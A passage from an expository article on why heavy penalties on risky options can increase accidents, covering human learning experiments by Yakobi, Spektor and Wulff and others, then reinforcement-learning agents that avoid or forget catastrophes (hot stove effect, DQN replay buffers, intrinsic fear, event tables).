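Outside this range, sample size matters much less. Below 0.5, High-Risk never gives a higher reward than Low-Risk in a round, so no sample can make it look better. Above 1.165, High-Risk is better for the agent, and more data would confirm that.

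The lower end of the range is the most dangerous for a sampler when Safe pays 1.35. Until the tax reaches 0.65, Low-Risk still has a higher frequent payoff than Safe. If the sample contains an accident that only High-Risk would have caused, the agent then falls back on Low-Risk instead of Safe. The same derivation gives these accident rates:

| Draws (k) | Tax below 0.5 | Tax between 0.5 and 0.65 | Tax above 0.65 |
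| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 2.6% | 4.8% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 2.2% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| 20 | 1.6% | 2.5% | 1.7% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 0.9% |

A tax of 0.6 is worse than no tax at every sample size in the table. Raising the tax to 0.8 would reduce accidents, but removing it would reduce them more for agents with 22 draws or fewer. If Safe pays only 0.6, a tax of 0.8 has the same problem, because Low-Risk, at 1.2, is still well above Safe. In that case, the simulated accident rate for naive samplers with κ = 9 is 4.9%, compared with 2.6% at a tax of 0.4.

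The first column has a single rate for all taxes below 0.5, including no tax. A moderate tax does not change these samplers' choices, because Low-Risk pays more than Safe's guaranteed 1.35 in every accident-free sample, with or without the tax. It can change their choices when Safe instead pays 3 points with probability .45 and otherwise nothing. If an agent draws five accident-free rounds and Safe paid 3 in three of them, Safe averages 1.8, which is less than Low-Risk pays untaxed but more than it pays with a tax of 0.4. With this variable payoff, a moderate tax moves some choices to Safe, while a heavy tax still moves others to High-Risk.

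For this version, Yakobi and colleagues' simulated naive samplers had accident rates of 2.0% without a tax, 1.7% with a tax of 0.4 and 2.8% with a tax of 0.8. The two-stage sampler's rate also fell and then rose, from 1.8% to 1.5% to 2.3%. Under the full-data rule, the rate fell with each increase in the tax, from 1.6% to 0.8% to 0.6%.

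## Experiments with people, and the dispute over how they remember

Yakobi and colleagues publicly registered their predictions before collecting any data. For the first experiment, they recruited 85 participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Participants had to learn what three buttons paid from full feedback, which stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds after each choice. The instructions said the options would stay the same throughout each 100-round game, so participants had no reason to treat old outcomes as out of date.

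In this experiment, the safe option gave either 3 points or nothing. Everyone first played a game without a tax, then games with taxes of 0.4 and 0.8 in random order. The second experiment had 161 new participants. The safe option gave a guaranteed 0.6 to 86 of them and 1.35 to the other 75. Each person played one game with a tax of 0.4 and one with a tax of 0.8.

| Safe pays | Tax | Safe chosen | Low-Risk chosen | High-Risk chosen | Accident rate |
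| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 or nothing | 0 | 43% | 50% | 7% | 1.9% |
| 3 or nothing | 0.4 | 58% | 36% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 3 or nothing | 0.8 | 63% | 14% | 23% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 28% | 62% | 10% | 2.48% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 30% | 21% | 49% | 3.56% |
| 1.35 | 0.4 | 42% | 54% | 4% | 1.86% |
| 1.35 | 0.8 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 2.33% |

The figures for the first experiment cover all 100 rounds, while those for the second cover only the last 75, for which the researchers had made their predictions.

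### The first experiment

The moderate tax reduced accidents, but the heavy tax brought them back almost to the level with no tax. When the tax rose from 0.4 to 0.8, Low-Risk lost 22 percentage points, of which 17 went to High-Risk and 5 to Safe. The benefit disappears when High-Risk gains half of what Low-Risk loses. Here it gained far more than half, so the accident rate rose. Between no tax and the heavy tax, Low-Risk lost 36 points and High-Risk gained 16, slightly less than half, so the accident rate was marginally lower under the heavy tax than with no tax.

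Even so, the share of choices that went to either risky option kept falling, from 57% without a tax to 42% and then 37%.

Accidents were significantly more common under the heavy tax than under the moderate one (p = .012), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points for the increase, but the heavy tax and no tax did not differ significantly. Yakobi and colleagues had predicted that the heavy tax would lead to the most accidents and the largest total share of risky choices of the three conditions. Neither prediction came true. The heavy tax was worse than the moderate one only for accidents, and it was no worse than no tax.

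The comparison with no tax is also the weaker one because the untaxed game always came first. People took fewer risks as a game went on. If some of that caution carried over to the next game, the heavy tax would look better against no tax than it should. The order of the two taxed games was random, so the comparison between them doesn't have this problem.

Some of the High-Risk choices were noise. Without a tax, High-Risk never pays more than Low-Risk in any round, yet people chose it 7% of the time. None of the models the researchers tested in advance allowed for such noise. The heavy tax raised the High-Risk share by about 17 points, much less than the researchers had expected from their simulations of naive samplers, which chose High-Risk 44% of the time under the basic version and 36% under the two-stage version.

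The full-data rule matched people's choices over the course of the games more closely than either sampler did. Its average squared error was 0.011, compared with 0.014 for the two-stage sampler and 0.023 for the basic one. But it wrongly implied that the heavy tax would be the safest. The harm from the heavy tax shrank with practice, as one would expect if people gradually drew on more of their experience. So the first experiment left open whether the backfire was due to inexperience and would have disappeared in a longer game.

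Participants also had very little money at stake. They received a dollar for every 1,000 points, so an accident cost two cents. Someone who chose High-Risk instead of Safe in all 100 rounds would have lost about 11 cents on average.

### The second experiment

For the second experiment, the researchers combined the two kinds of model. The resulting agent values each option partly by its average payoff over a small sample and partly by its average payoff over the whole game, and sometimes repeats its last choice. The model predicted that the heavy tax would do lasting harm if Safe paid 0.6. If Safe paid 1.35, the tax would do harm only in about the first 25 rounds, and would then reduce accidents from 1.9% to 1.7%. The researchers registered both predictions.

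The heavy tax did harm in both cases. With Safe at 0.6, the effect was large and the evidence strong (p < .001). Low-Risk lost 41 percentage points, 39 of them to High-Risk, and the option with the lowest expected value became the most popular of the three. With Safe at 1.35, accidents rose by about half a percentage point, and the evidence was weaker (p = .03). Low-Risk lost 43 points, 29 of them to High-Risk.

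The failed prediction makes the case against heavy taxes stronger than the researchers had expected. After seeing every payoff for 25 rounds, people still chose High-Risk a third of the time, although it yields only 0.21 points on average and Safe guaranteed 1.35. Low stakes are also a less convincing explanation here, because a dollar now took only 80 points. An accident therefore cost 25 cents, and playing High-Risk for a whole game earned about $1.43 less on average than playing Safe.

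Comparing the two experiments also suggests that people attended to what usually happens. Over all 100 rounds at a tax of 0.8, people chose Safe 63% of the time when it paid 3 or nothing, but only 49% of the time when it paid a guaranteed 1.35, which has the same expected value. The full-data rule implies about 84% or more for both. The guaranteed version is the best of the three options only in the 6% of rounds in which High-Risk causes an accident. The variable version is the best in almost half of all rounds, because 3 points is more than any other option pays. This comparison is less reliable than those within each experiment because it involves different groups at different rates of pay, but the gap is in the direction expected if people rely on small samples.

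### How many outcomes people seemed to use

When Yakobi and colleagues fitted the models to the results afterwards, the best values of κ, the largest sample any agent draws, were much larger than the 9 they had assumed. The basic sampler fitted best with a κ of 47, which means the average agent draws 24 rounds. The two-stage sampler fitted best with a κ of 24, or about 13 rounds per stage on average. The combined model also fitted best with samples of 13 on average, and with no weight on the average over the whole game, which the researchers had included to explain why the harm faded.

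Samples of this size are still small enough for the heavy tax to backfire. The earlier calculation put the limit at a κ of about 90 for the basic sampler with Safe at 1.35.

But a parameter that has to be changed for each new problem isn't much use for prediction. The researchers considered two explanations for the change. People may draw more outcomes when they have three options instead of two, or the models may fit about equally well over a wide range of sample sizes, making the estimate imprecise. To find out which, they applied the new values to six older problems with two options, and concluded that the fit was only slightly worse and the estimate therefore imprecise. That reading is generous, because the two-stage sampler's error more than doubled, from 0.0027 to 0.0059, and the basic sampler's more than tripled. Still, both errors remained far below the full-data rule's 0.0436, so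 the older results also support some kind of limited sample.

### The delta rule

Spektor and Wulff accept that the heavy tax backfired but explain it differently. In their account, people don't look back through past rounds at all. They keep one running estimate of what each option is worth and adjust it after every round. The adjustment follows the delta rule:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × latest payoff.

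The step size α is between 0 and 1. With α = .16, an estimate of 1 rises to 1.16 after a payoff of 2. All estimates start at 0. Because participants saw every payoff, the learner updates all three estimates in each round.

Each delta-rule update multiplies the weight of every earlier payoff by 1 − α. With α = .16, a payoff from nine rounds before the latest one has about a fifth of the latest one's weight. With α = 1, only the latest payoff counts. An accident's influence therefore fades as new payoffs come in, whereas a naive sampler is as likely to draw an accident from 50 rounds ago as one from the last round. The delta rule also needs much less memory, because it stores one number per option while a sampler stores the whole history.

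Spektor and Wulff first fitted a single step size to the average choices in the two experiments, assuming that people always chose the option with the highest estimate. The best fit was .16, and with it the delta rule reproduced the backfire. They then used the step size fitted to one experiment to predict the other. For the first experiment, the delta rule's error was 0.006 and the two-stage sampler's was 0.009. For the second, the delta rule's error was 0.010 and the combined model's was 0.007. This comparison gave the delta rule an advantage, because its step size came from the same three-option problem, while the values for the sampling models came from earlier research on other problems.

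Next they fitted a step size to each of the 246 participants separately. They added a probability of choosing at random, since real choices are too erratic for a rule that always picks the highest estimate. Participants fell into two groups. About 32%, whom Spektor and Wulff call myopic, had step sizes of .85 or more, which means that they used only the last one or two outcomes. Another 64% had step sizes of .15 or less and therefore long memories. Almost no participant was well described by .16, the step size that best fit the average.

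Both groups chose Safe more often after an accident, but the effect lasted longer among participants with long memories. Among myopic participants, the odds of choosing Safe were 2.6 times their usual level right after an accident and back to normal a round later. Among those with long memories, the odds were 2.3 times their usual level at first and still about 1.4 times in each of the next two rounds. In the taxed games, myopic participants averaged 3.08 accidents and the others 1.82. The heavy tax added 0.8 accidents for myopic participants and 0.36 for the others.

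Spektor and Wulff estimate that 95 accidents would not have happened if the myopic third had behaved like the rest. Placing everyone under the moderate tax instead of the heavy one would have prevented 115, and doing both would have prevented 197. They conclude that helping a minority remember accidents would be almost as effective as lowering the tax for everyone. This assumes that some intervention could give myopic people a long memory, which these experiments did not test.

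### Effective sample size and recovery from an accident

A step size can be converted into a sample size, which makes the two accounts easier to compare. Under the delta rule, the latest payoff has weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the one before that α(1 − α)², and so on. In a plain average of N payoffs, each has weight 1/N, and the squares of the weights add up to 1/N. The sum of squares determines how much an average of independent payoffs fluctuates by chance. For the delta rule it is

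α² + α²(1 − α)² + α²(1 − α)⁴ + … = α / (2 − α).

Once the starting value has faded, the estimate therefore fluctuates as much as a plain average of

N = (2 − α) / α

payoffs. This is the effective sample size. At the fitted step size of .16 it is 11.5, close to the 13 or so draws per stage in the fitted two-stage sampler. The two research teams disagree about which outcomes people use, but their models of the average participant use similar amounts of data.

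The delta rule also determines how long an accident keeps a learner away from High-Risk. Suppose that Safe pays a certain 1.35, and that the learner's estimate for High-Risk has settled at 1.5 after a long run without accidents. An accident then lowers the estimate by 21.5α. Each accident-free round multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α, so after n such rounds the estimate is

1.5 − 21.5α(1 − α)ⁿ.

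High-Risk overtakes Safe again as soon as the gap is below 0.15. High-Risk has an accident about once every 17 rounds on average, and the last column of the table gives the chance that it overtakes Safe before its next accident.

| Step size | Effective sample size | Accident-free rounds until High-Risk leads again | Chance of a run that long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| .9 | 1.2 | 3 | 83% |
| .16 | 11.5 | 18 | 33% |
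| .05 | 39 | 39 | 9% |

(The two 39s are a coincidence.) A learner with a step size of .9 returns to High-Risk long before the next accident is due. With a step size of .16, it returns at about the time the next accident is due. With .05, another accident usually comes first and lowers the estimate again, so the learner mostly stays with Safe. For a learner who always follows the estimates, the last column is also an upper limit on how often High-Risk has a higher estimate than Safe in the long run. The true figure can be lower because an older accident that hasn't faded yet slows the recovery.

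At the fitted step size of .16, this limit equals 33%, the share of choices that went to High-Risk in the experiment. The match is not independent confirmation, because Spektor and Wulff chose the step size to fit those choices, and hardly any participant had a step size near that value.

The recovery times also show that the myopic group effectively considered only the last round. These participants stopped favouring Safe after a single accident-free round. With Safe at 1.35, a delta-rule learner returns to High-Risk that quickly only if its step size is above about .993. At .9, it would stay away for two further choices. Spektor and Wulff doubt that the delta rule fully explains this behaviour. Poor memory would not produce one group that forgets everything and another that forgets almost nothing. They suggest that some participants may have been trying to win as many individual rounds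 as possible, while others wanted a high total.

### The reply

Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022), in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*, answered with a test in which the two models differed only in how they valued options. The original sampling models had always chosen the option with the best sample, while Spektor and Wulff had allowed individual participants to make random choices. Erev and colleagues gave both models the same chance of a random choice. One model valued options by the delta rule, and the other by the average of a random sample of past rounds.

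Every participant played at least two games with different taxes, so the researchers could fit each model to a person's choices at one tax and predict their choices at another. A designer would face a similar question before changing a penalty. Random sampling made better predictions for 157 of the 246 participants (64%), and the delta rule did so for 34%. When the researchers instead fitted the models to the first half of each game and predicted the second half, random sampling did better in 66% of the games.

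Neither model predicted individuals well. Spread over all 57,700 choices, the published scores mean that the sampling model gave a probability of about 41% to the option a person actually chose. The delta rule gave it 36%, and blind guessing among three options would give it 33%. (These are geometric averages, which punish confident mistakes heavily.)

One reason is that both models leave out inertia, the tendency to repeat the last choice. In the second experiment, people repeated their last choice about 80% of the time. With the fitted parameters, the delta rule implied repetition rates of 53% to 66%, depending on the condition, and random sampling implied 58% to 71%. A forecaster who ignored the payoffs and always gave repetition an 80% chance would have assigned about 53% to the actual choices in that experiment. Both models describe how people value options, but much of what people did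 from one round to the next depended on something else.

The reply's most direct evidence against the delta rule concerns recency. Erev and colleagues measured how much more often people chose an option right after a round in which it had paid best than after other rounds. The median difference was .16, about what random sampling implies, whereas the delta rule implied .41. The participants' recency scores also did not form two clusters, as they should have if a third of people had used only the last outcome or two.

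The original experiments contain a similar clue. Yakobi and colleagues looked at stretches of ten rounds with at most one High-Risk accident. People chose High-Risk 15.5% of the time immediately after the accident, 21% two to five rounds later, and 18% six to ten rounds later. If the accident had just faded from memory, the share should have kept rising. The final drop is small but statistically significant, and it fits the wavy reaction to rare events found in earlier studies. A plain random sampler doesn't produce this pattern either.

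Erev and colleagues also showed that inertia distorts estimates of the delta rule's parameters. They simulated agents that followed the rule with a 1% rate of random choice but repeated their last choice in 90% of rounds. When they fitted the delta rule to these choices without allowing for repetition, they estimated the rate of random choice at 70%. Inertia barely changed the estimates when they repeated the exercise with a random sampler. This is a good reason to distrust the error rates in the 2021 analysis, but less reason to distrust the myopic group, because the estimated step size stayed near .9 at every level of inertia.

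Fitting one step size to each group of participants gives a stronger argument against the split. The best-fitting step size was .01 where Safe paid 3 or nothing, .02 where it paid 1.35 and .99 where it paid 0.6. Yakobi and colleagues had assigned people to the last two groups at random, so the groups should have had similar memories, and it seems unlikely that a different safe payoff would make people go from remembering everything to remembering one round. The corresponding best-fitting sample sizes of 20, 20 and 10 also vary, but they are much more plausible.

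On balance, the reply makes the stronger case about prediction, though Erev and colleagues were defending their own earlier work. Their test was fairer than the 2021 comparison because it used one choice rule for both models and judged them on choices they hadn't been fitted to. Erev and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't show that people literally draw random rounds from memory. They also point out that their model would fail badly in a task with an obvious repeating pattern, which most people would soon learn to follow.

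### Where the accounts agree, and how to separate them

Whichever account is right, people in these experiments chose as if most past rounds had little or no influence. A sampler usually draws no rounds with an accident, and a delta-rule learner with a large step size has usually had time to recover from the last accident, so in both cases the frequent payoffs mostly decide the choice. When Erev and colleagues fit the two models to individuals, both reproduced the increase in accidents between the moderate and the heavy tax in all three versions of the problem, so the case for expecting a backfire doesn't depend on settling the dispute.

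The best remedy may depend on how people remember accidents. If they forget accidents within a few rounds, a reminder should come shortly after each accident, and it would matter mainly to the myopic third. If they instead recall a few rounds drawn from their whole history, the risk of missing the accidents is spread more evenly over time and across people, and lowering the tax looks more dependable.

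Spektor and Wulff proposed an experiment that could distinguish between the accounts, in which the payoffs change suddenly in the middle of a game. A delta-rule learner would adapt as the influence of the old payoffs faded, while a random sampler would keep drawing rounds from before the change. Neither such a test of the tax problem nor an independent replication of the original experiments appears to have been published. All the evidence on this problem comes from the same 246 people.

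In a related experiment described by Erev and Marx, people chose for 100 rounds among a guaranteed payoff of 0 and two gambles with similar expected returns. They chose the guaranteed 0 only 12% of the time when the gambles tended to do well in different rounds, but 34% of the time when the gambles tended to win and lose together. This difference would not affect someone comparing long-run averages, but it matters in a small sample, because two gambles that do well in different rounds will rarely both look bad. The result supports the idea that people compare options using the same few rounds, but a delta-rule learner with a large step size would show the same pattern.

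The delta rule has done better in a task where conditions changed. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* found that a version with varying step sizes gave the best general description of how people learn how reliable an automated system is. In the studies it modelled, the system's reliability shifted abruptly, so it made sense to give recent outcomes more weight. In the tax problem, the payoffs never change within a game. People may well use different methods in the two settings, in which case a result from one won't settle the dispute about the other.

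### Rare losses that are also extreme

If people and animals gave special weight to disasters, High-Risk's accidents would deter them even after a handful of other outcomes. The strongest evidence for this comes from rats. In *Specific Sensitivity to Rare and Extreme Events*, Degoulet, Willem and colleagues (2024) let 20 rats choose among four openings over 41 sessions. Each opening delivered sugar pellets or a period of waiting. Two of them also had a less than 1% chance of imposing a 240-second wait, a fifth of a session. Thirteen rats avoided these two openings almost completely, accepting smaller everyday gains and larger everyday losses to do so. They avoided them more strongly after experiencing one of the long waits.

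This behavior is the opposite of choosing by the frequent payoff. A standard model that learns a value for each option could not reproduce it, so Degoulet and colleagues had to give extreme outcomes a separate weight. In an assessment published with the study, the editors call the evidence for a specific sensitivity to such outcomes incomplete, because it is hard to distinguish from a general dislike of risk.

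People seem to neglect rare events less when the outcome is extreme, but they still neglect them. In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* (2023), Mason, Ludvig and colleagues had 250 students make repeated choices with full feedback. One choice was between a certain loss of 4 points and a 10% chance of losing 40, the worst outcome in the game. The two options were equally good on average, but the students took the gamble 79% of the time. They took it 91% of the time in a comparable choice where the rare bad outcome was winning nothing instead of 40 points, which was not the worst outcome in that game.

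Random sampling does not reproduce this difference, but Mason and colleagues reproduced it by making extreme outcomes slightly more likely to be sampled. The same adjustment might explain part of the puzzle about sample sizes in the tax experiments. If accidents come to mind more easily than ordinary rounds, a person who recalls only a few rounds will miss fewer accidents than a random sampler would, so a random-sampling model will need a larger sample to match. This is a conjecture, and no one appears to have fitted the adjusted model to the tax data.

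The rats' long wait was also much more extreme than the accidents in the tax problem. Degoulet and colleagues designed their extreme outcomes to lie more than 10 standard deviations from the average. A loss of 20 points lies only about 4 standard deviations below High-Risk's average, and it cost participants 2 cents in one experiment and 25 cents in the other. A heavy tax might therefore backfire less often when the untaxed alternative can cause a catastrophe that people remember.

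## Agents that learn the value of each action

The delta rule, which Spektor and Wulff fitted to people's choices, is also the core of Q-learning, a standard method for training agents by trial and error. A Q-learner keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that follows from taking action a in situation s. After each step, it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)].

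The bracket contains the reward r and γ times the highest estimate for any action in the next situation s′. In the three-option problem, each round ends with its payoff and nothing carries over to the next, so the second term is zero. With a constant step size α, the remaining update is the delta rule.

Participants in the tax experiments saw the outcome of every option, but a Q-learner usually receives only the reward for the action it takes, so its choices determine which value estimates it can correct.

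### The hot stove effect

Suppose an agent tries High-Risk a few times, has an accident and switches to Safe. Its estimate for High-Risk is now much too low, but it no longer takes that action and so gets no payoffs that could raise the estimate. An agent that overrates an action keeps taking it, so the payoffs correct its estimate. This difference biases agents towards caution. Denrell and March named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a stove lid and then avoids cold ones too.

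Haupt and Narayanan (2022) proved in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* that epsilon-greedy, a widely used algorithm, can learn to avoid risky actions without being designed to. The algorithm tracks the average payoff of each action. It usually takes the action with the highest average, but with a small probability ε it picks one at random. In their example, lever A always pays 0, while lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both levers pay 0 on average, yet the probability that the agent chooses A approaches 1 as the rounds go on.

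This happens because the agent pulls lever B in almost every round while the running total of B's payoffs is above zero, so the total changes quickly and soon falls below zero. Once the total is negative, the agent pulls B only in its occasional random rounds, so the total hardly changes and can stay negative for a very long time.

The proof requires exploration to decrease slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring. The best action must also give a fixed reward, and the rewards of the other actions must be symmetric around their averages. Simulations suggest that the effect extends beyond these conditions. Agents still avoided risk when rewards were asymmetric, and when no action gave a fixed reward, they still favoured actions with less variable rewards, though not exclusively. Even a risky action that was better by 0.1 points on average was at a disadvantage for a long time.

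Haupt and Narayanan propose two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the agent's probability of choosing that action at the time, so payoffs from unlikely choices count for more. It removes the bias only when there are two actions and plenty of exploration. Dividing by the probability itself would make the payoff estimates unbiased, but in simulations it made the agent seek risk. The second correction adds a bonus of ρ√(log t / N) to the average of an action that the agent has taken N times in t rounds. The bonus grows while the agent avoids the action, until the agent tries it again. If ρ is large enough, this works for any number of equally good actions.

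These corrections suit the problem Haupt and Narayanan address, in which, for example, a lending algorithm rejects a group of applicants only because their repayment records vary more. In the three-option problem, the risky options really are worse than Safe, so a correction that sends the agent back to them also causes accidents.

### Before and after the first accident

Lever B has an even chance of losing on the first pull, so the agent can become cautious immediately. In the three-option problem, losses from High-Risk are rare, so an agent with few samples overrates it and takes too much risk until the first accident. The hot stove effect makes the agent cautious only after that.

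We can work out the effect of the tax on an epsilon-greedy learner if we leave out its random choices and let it start with one accident-free try of each option. At a tax of 0.8, its averages are then 1.5 for High-Risk, 1.35 for Safe and 1.2 for Low-Risk. It chooses High-Risk until it has an accident, which takes about 17 rounds on average. An accident on the nth try lowers High-Risk's average to 1.5 − 21.5/n, which is below Safe's average unless n is at least 144. The learner therefore almost always switches to Safe after its first accident and never goes back, so it has no more accidents.

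At a tax of 0.4, the averages are 1.6 for Low-Risk, 1.5 for High-Risk and 1.35 for Safe. The learner chooses Low-Risk until it has an accident there, which takes about 33 rounds. It then moves to High-Risk, which still has a clean record, and has a second accident before it settles on Safe. The expected number of accidents after T rounds is

1 − 0.94^T at a tax of 0.8, and

2 − 3 × 0.97^T + 0.94^T at a tax of 0.4.

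| Rounds | Expected accidents, tax 0.4 | Expected accidents, tax 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 23 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 50 | 1.39 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.86 | 1.00 |

(The formula for 0.4 ignores the few learners who return to Low-Risk because their accident there came very late.) The heavy tax has caused more accidents in total than the moderate one up to round 23, and fewer from round 24 on. The comparison with no tax changes at the same round. These figures come from the payoffs, and no one appears to have tested them on a trained agent. They differ from the experiments on people, where the heavy tax still did harm after round 25. People who had left High-Risk could still see it yield 1.5 round after round, while this learner no longer sees its payoffs.

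A learner with a constant step size eventually returns to High-Risk, because its random choices gradually correct its estimate. With a step size of .16, it needs 18 accident-free tries, the same number as under full feedback. But if it makes a random choice in one round out of ten, it tries High-Risk only about once in 30 rounds, so 18 tries take about 540 rounds. In the long run, at a tax of 0.8, it chooses High-Risk at most 5% of the time, compared with at most 33% under full feedback, and most of those choices are random. With a step size of .9, it chooses High-Risk 17% of the time, compared with at most 83% under full feedback.

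This protection is weaker when the agent faces many different situations. An agent that keeps separate estimates for 1,000 situations may need an accident in each one before it avoids High-Risk in all of them. If each situation comes up fewer than 24 times, the agent never gets past the period when the heavy tax is the more dangerous one. Although generalising from one situation to another causes other problems, an agent that does so needs fewer accidents.

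### Early outcomes in people

The hot stove effect requires that the learner can stop trying an option. In *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice*, Ludvig, McMillan and colleagues (2026) studied people who could not stop trying the options. In their first two experiments, 382 students chose between doors that gave a fixed or a varying number of points, and saw only the result of the door they chose. For some students, the risky doors gave the better of their two outcomes 80% of the time in the first block of 80 trials and 20% in the third. Other students had these blocks in the opposite order. From the fourth block on, both outcomes were equally likely for everyone.

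The early odds strongly affected choices in the first block, and the differences persisted in the second. By the last two blocks, there was no sign that the early odds still mattered. But half of the trials offered only one door, which the students had to open, so they kept getting new outcomes from every door. The experiments therefore don't test the hot stove effect, but they suggest that people can correct a bad first impression when they have to keep sampling.

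The early range of outcomes had a more lasting effect. In a third experiment, which analyzed data from 372 people, some participants began with an additional door that paid 5 or 95 points, more extreme than anything behind the other doors. In the final block, long after that door was removed, they were more willing than others to gamble on an even chance of 20 or 40 points instead of taking a certain 30. Participants who saw the extreme door only later showed no such change. The evidence is modest because, although the group difference on this choice was significant (p = .008), an overall test of the main measure, which also included a choice between higher payoffs, was not (p = .12).

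If the result holds, an early disaster with one option could make people less afraid of a moderate loss from another. A Q-learner with a separate estimate for each action wouldn't show this effect, because its estimate for one action doesn't depend on the range of outcomes from the others.

### Networks that forget catastrophes

Keeping a separate estimate for every situation is practical only in small tasks. A deep Q-network, or DQN, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action in any situation, including ones the agent has never encountered. It stores recent steps in a replay buffer and trains on small random batches from the buffer. Once the buffer is full, each new step replaces the oldest one.

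If an agent stores its value estimates in a table, the estimate for an action it avoids stays the same. A neural network computes all its estimates from the same parameters, so training on other situations can change the estimate for the avoided action. Once the agent has learned to avoid an accident, it stops producing examples of it, and the old examples eventually drop out of the buffer of past experience used for training. The agent can then forget that the action is dangerous and start taking it again.

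Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues demonstrated this in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2018, first circulated in 2016). In their simplest task, a player on a hill can step left or right. The reward is higher further up, but a player who goes too far right falls off. A good policy only has to turn back before the edge, and a DQN quickly learned one. With further training, the DQN switched to always moving right, and it kept falling off periodically.

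A larger penalty doesn't solve this problem. It makes each update that includes a fall larger, but it has no effect once the buffer contains no falls. Lipton and colleagues add that storing every experience would not be enough either, because falls would become a vanishingly small share of the training data.

Even a huge buffer can hold few examples of a particular action. Suppose it holds a million steps, the agent acts at random 1% of the time, and a situation like the three-option problem comes up once in 1,000 steps. If the agent currently avoids High-Risk, the buffer contains about 1,000 visits to this situation, but the agent chose High-Risk in only about three of them. The chance that none of those choices led to an accident is about 82%. In that case, every High-Risk choice in the buffer has a reward of 1.5, and High-Risk looks like the best option at a tax of 0.8. If the buffer has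 also lost Low-Risk's accidents, Low-Risk looks best at a tax of 0.4. A heavy tax could therefore make forgetting more dangerous, though no one appears to have tested this.

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, found that accidents persisted in a different kind of agent, which learned the video game Pong without a replay buffer. They counted any move that brought the agent's paddle close to the bottom of the screen as a catastrophe. At first, a human blocked all such moves. The agent then played without the human's blocking, but with a penalty for catastrophes that was larger than the most it could earn in a game. It mostly stayed out of the forbidden zone, but the rate of catastrophes seemed to level off above zero.

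To find the cause, the researchers measured how often a version of the agent that was still blocked tried to enter the zone:

| Choice of action | Attempts per game while learning | Attempts per game with learning off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partly random | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the agent's random choices raised the rate of catastrophic moves while the agent was still learning, so those choices were not the main cause. The rate fell only when the researchers switched learning off. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues concluded that the agent kept forgetting how bad these moves were.

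Another obstacle arose in Space Invaders, where the DQN clipped every reward to +1 or −1. Clipping helps keep training stable, but here it kept the penalty from outweighing the rest of the game.

These agents were small and early, but the problem also appeared in a more realistic setting. In *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*, Kompella, Walsh and colleagues (2022) trained agents to drive in the racing simulator Gran Turismo Sport, with penalties for leaving the track. As the agents improved, they left the track so rarely that their policies no longer benefited from those examples. An agent would drive clean laps for a while, then start cutting corners, incur penalties and learn to stay on the track again.

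### Keeping the danger in the training data

Lipton and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of a catastrophe within the next few steps. This network trains on equal numbers of examples from separate stores of dangerous and safe situations, so catastrophes remain in its training data however rare they become. They multiplied its prediction by a constant λ and subtracted the result from the target in the Q-learning update. The agent is therefore penalized for approaching danger even when no catastrophe follows.

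With this predictor, the agents on the hill stopped falling off within 14 runs. The predictor also greatly reduced failures when agents had to balance a pole on a cart, but only if it predicted them early enough. When it predicted a failure just five steps ahead, the agent could no longer keep the pole from falling.

The results in video games, where each lost life counted as a catastrophe, were less consistent. In Asteroids, the agent scored more points and lost fewer lives. In Seaquest, it scored more but lost lives about as often as before. Lipton and colleagues suggest that it may have found a way to trade lives for points, which would mean it accepted the penalty because the reward was large enough.

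In the three-option problem, an exact predictor would help considerably if it scored actions instead of situations. It would assign a danger of .03 to Low-Risk and .06 to High-Risk. With λ set to 26 and no other penalty, the agent would lose 0.78 points each time it chose Low-Risk and 1.56 each time it chose High-Risk. Their frequent payoffs would fall to 1.22 and −0.06, both below Safe. A penalty of 26 applied only when an accident occurred would leave both frequent payoffs above Safe.

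However, a predictor trained on equal numbers of dangerous and safe examples would not be exact. If the agent had tried all three options equally often, the predictor would assign about .50 to Low-Risk and .67 to High-Risk. The order is right, but High-Risk no longer looks twice as dangerous as Low-Risk. The designer would also need a much smaller λ to get penalties of similar size.

Showing the agent more catastrophes has worked less well. Lipton and colleagues drew catastrophes from the buffer more often, but this did not improve on the ordinary DQN. In *Learning Robust and Adaptive Real-World Continuous Control Using Simulation and Transfer Learning*, Ferguson and Law (2018) found that their simulated car still crashed periodically after hundreds of millions of training steps, so they saved the starting position of every run that ended badly and began some later runs from there. The car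 drove more cautiously, but its average reward did not improve. Since the reward combined crashes with successful arrivals, the average alone can't show whether the car crashed less.

Kompella and colleagues had more success with a separate buffer for important events. In the driving task, this buffer stored the car's returns to the track after leaving it, along with the seven seconds before each return. It supplied only 1% of the training data. Forgetting still occurred, but in the later part of training, 88.9% of policies completed their test laps without a penalty for leaving the track, up from 74.7% with a single buffer. The worst run with the separate buffer left the track less often than the best run without it, and the best lap times differed by only about 0.15 seconds.

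Storing the run-up to each catastrophe may explain why this method worked when sampling catastrophes more often did not. An agent avoids leaving the track by steering differently several seconds earlier, so it has to learn the value of those earlier actions. Lipton and colleagues' predictor also marks the approach to a catastrophe as dangerous, which they concluded was necessary.

When outcomes depend on chance, separate buffers can make an agent overestimate the probability of accidents, because it trains on them more often than they occur. Kompella and colleagues derive weights that correct for this, but warn that an aggressive correction might slow learning.

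### Penalties that come too early

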